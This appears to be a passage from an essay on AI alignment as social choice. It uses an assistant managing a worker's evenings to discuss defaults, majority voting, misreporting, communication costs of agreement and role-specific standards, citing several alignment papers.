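The user has a strong claim to decide about her own evenings, because she bears most of the loss and usually knows most about herself. Letting each of the 100 users choose a setting for extra work, free evenings or shorter hours would remove much of the conflict between them. But some people never change a setting, and those who work from habit seem especially likely to leave it alone, so the developer would still decide for them by choosing the default. Users have a weaker claim when an arrangement affects others, such as a colleague who has to cover Ana's free evenings.

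Developers already make many of these decisions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledged that all three criteria are partly subjective, and wrote that those who deploy an AI would have to take responsibility for how they define alignment. Acknowledging this is better than pretending the criteria are neutral, but being responsible for a decision doesn't give someone the right to make it. A developer that sells the assistant to employers may be drawn to a default that favors extra work.

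Some decisions about whose values count are easy to overlook. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the loss function, the formula that training minimises, as a "hidden ballot box" because it combines people's conflicting judgements according to a particular voting rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that a developer sets people's voting weights by choosing whom to recruit as labellers. Their method makes such choices explicit, but they leave open who should make them.

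A decision made through a public process could be more legitimate than one made by a developer, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the 20. If the 100 users voted, extra work would win by 80 to 20. Protecting the 20 would require limits on what the majority may do, such as a guaranteed minimum, and the participants would have to agree on those limits before voting.

People may also misreport what they want, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can reward annotators for doing so. Nobody gains by lying if the assistant picks a participant at random and does what that person wants, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method can lose nearly all the achievable welfare. The worst cases arise when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

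Reaching agreement also takes work. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much $N$ participants, human or AI, must communicate to reach approximate agreement on $M$ objectives. In the worst case, the number of bits they exchange grows at least in proportion to

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how much disagreement they will tolerate. Going from 10 participants to 100 multiplies this bound by 100, and going from 5 objectives to 50 multiplies it by 10. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small list of values instead of trying to encode all of them. The model is generous, since its participants reason well and communicate honestly. They also disagree only in their beliefs about each objective, whereas the 80 and the 20 could agree about every fact and still want different evenings.

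### Standards for the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether combining preferences is the right aim. People's stated preferences may not reflect their welfare, and combining them can ignore differences in what people want from AI. The paper proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. A tutoring program and a scheduling assistant would have different standards, and neither would need a formula for what humanity wants.

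The standards for Ana's assistant might require it to get her consent before adding to her working hours, occasionally offer her a free evening, and never hide an option because her employer would prefer her not to take it. A good human secretary could follow these rules without knowing why Ana works late. If the assistant breaks one, Ana can also make a specific complaint, which is harder to do with a reward function.

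Such standards still allow some errors. If the assistant needs Ana's consent to add hours, an Ana who likes the work may miss some of it when she is too busy to reply. If it takes her consent at face value, an Ana who works from habit will probably agree to the extra hours and lose 4 an evening. The negotiators would have to decide which of these mistakes they mind less.

The result would also depend on who took part. Employers, employees and their families might want different rules for the same assistant, and people who work from habit may not know that they have a separate interest to defend. But negotiators can discuss whether an assistant should ask before adding work hours without first agreeing on a numerical value for a lost evening.
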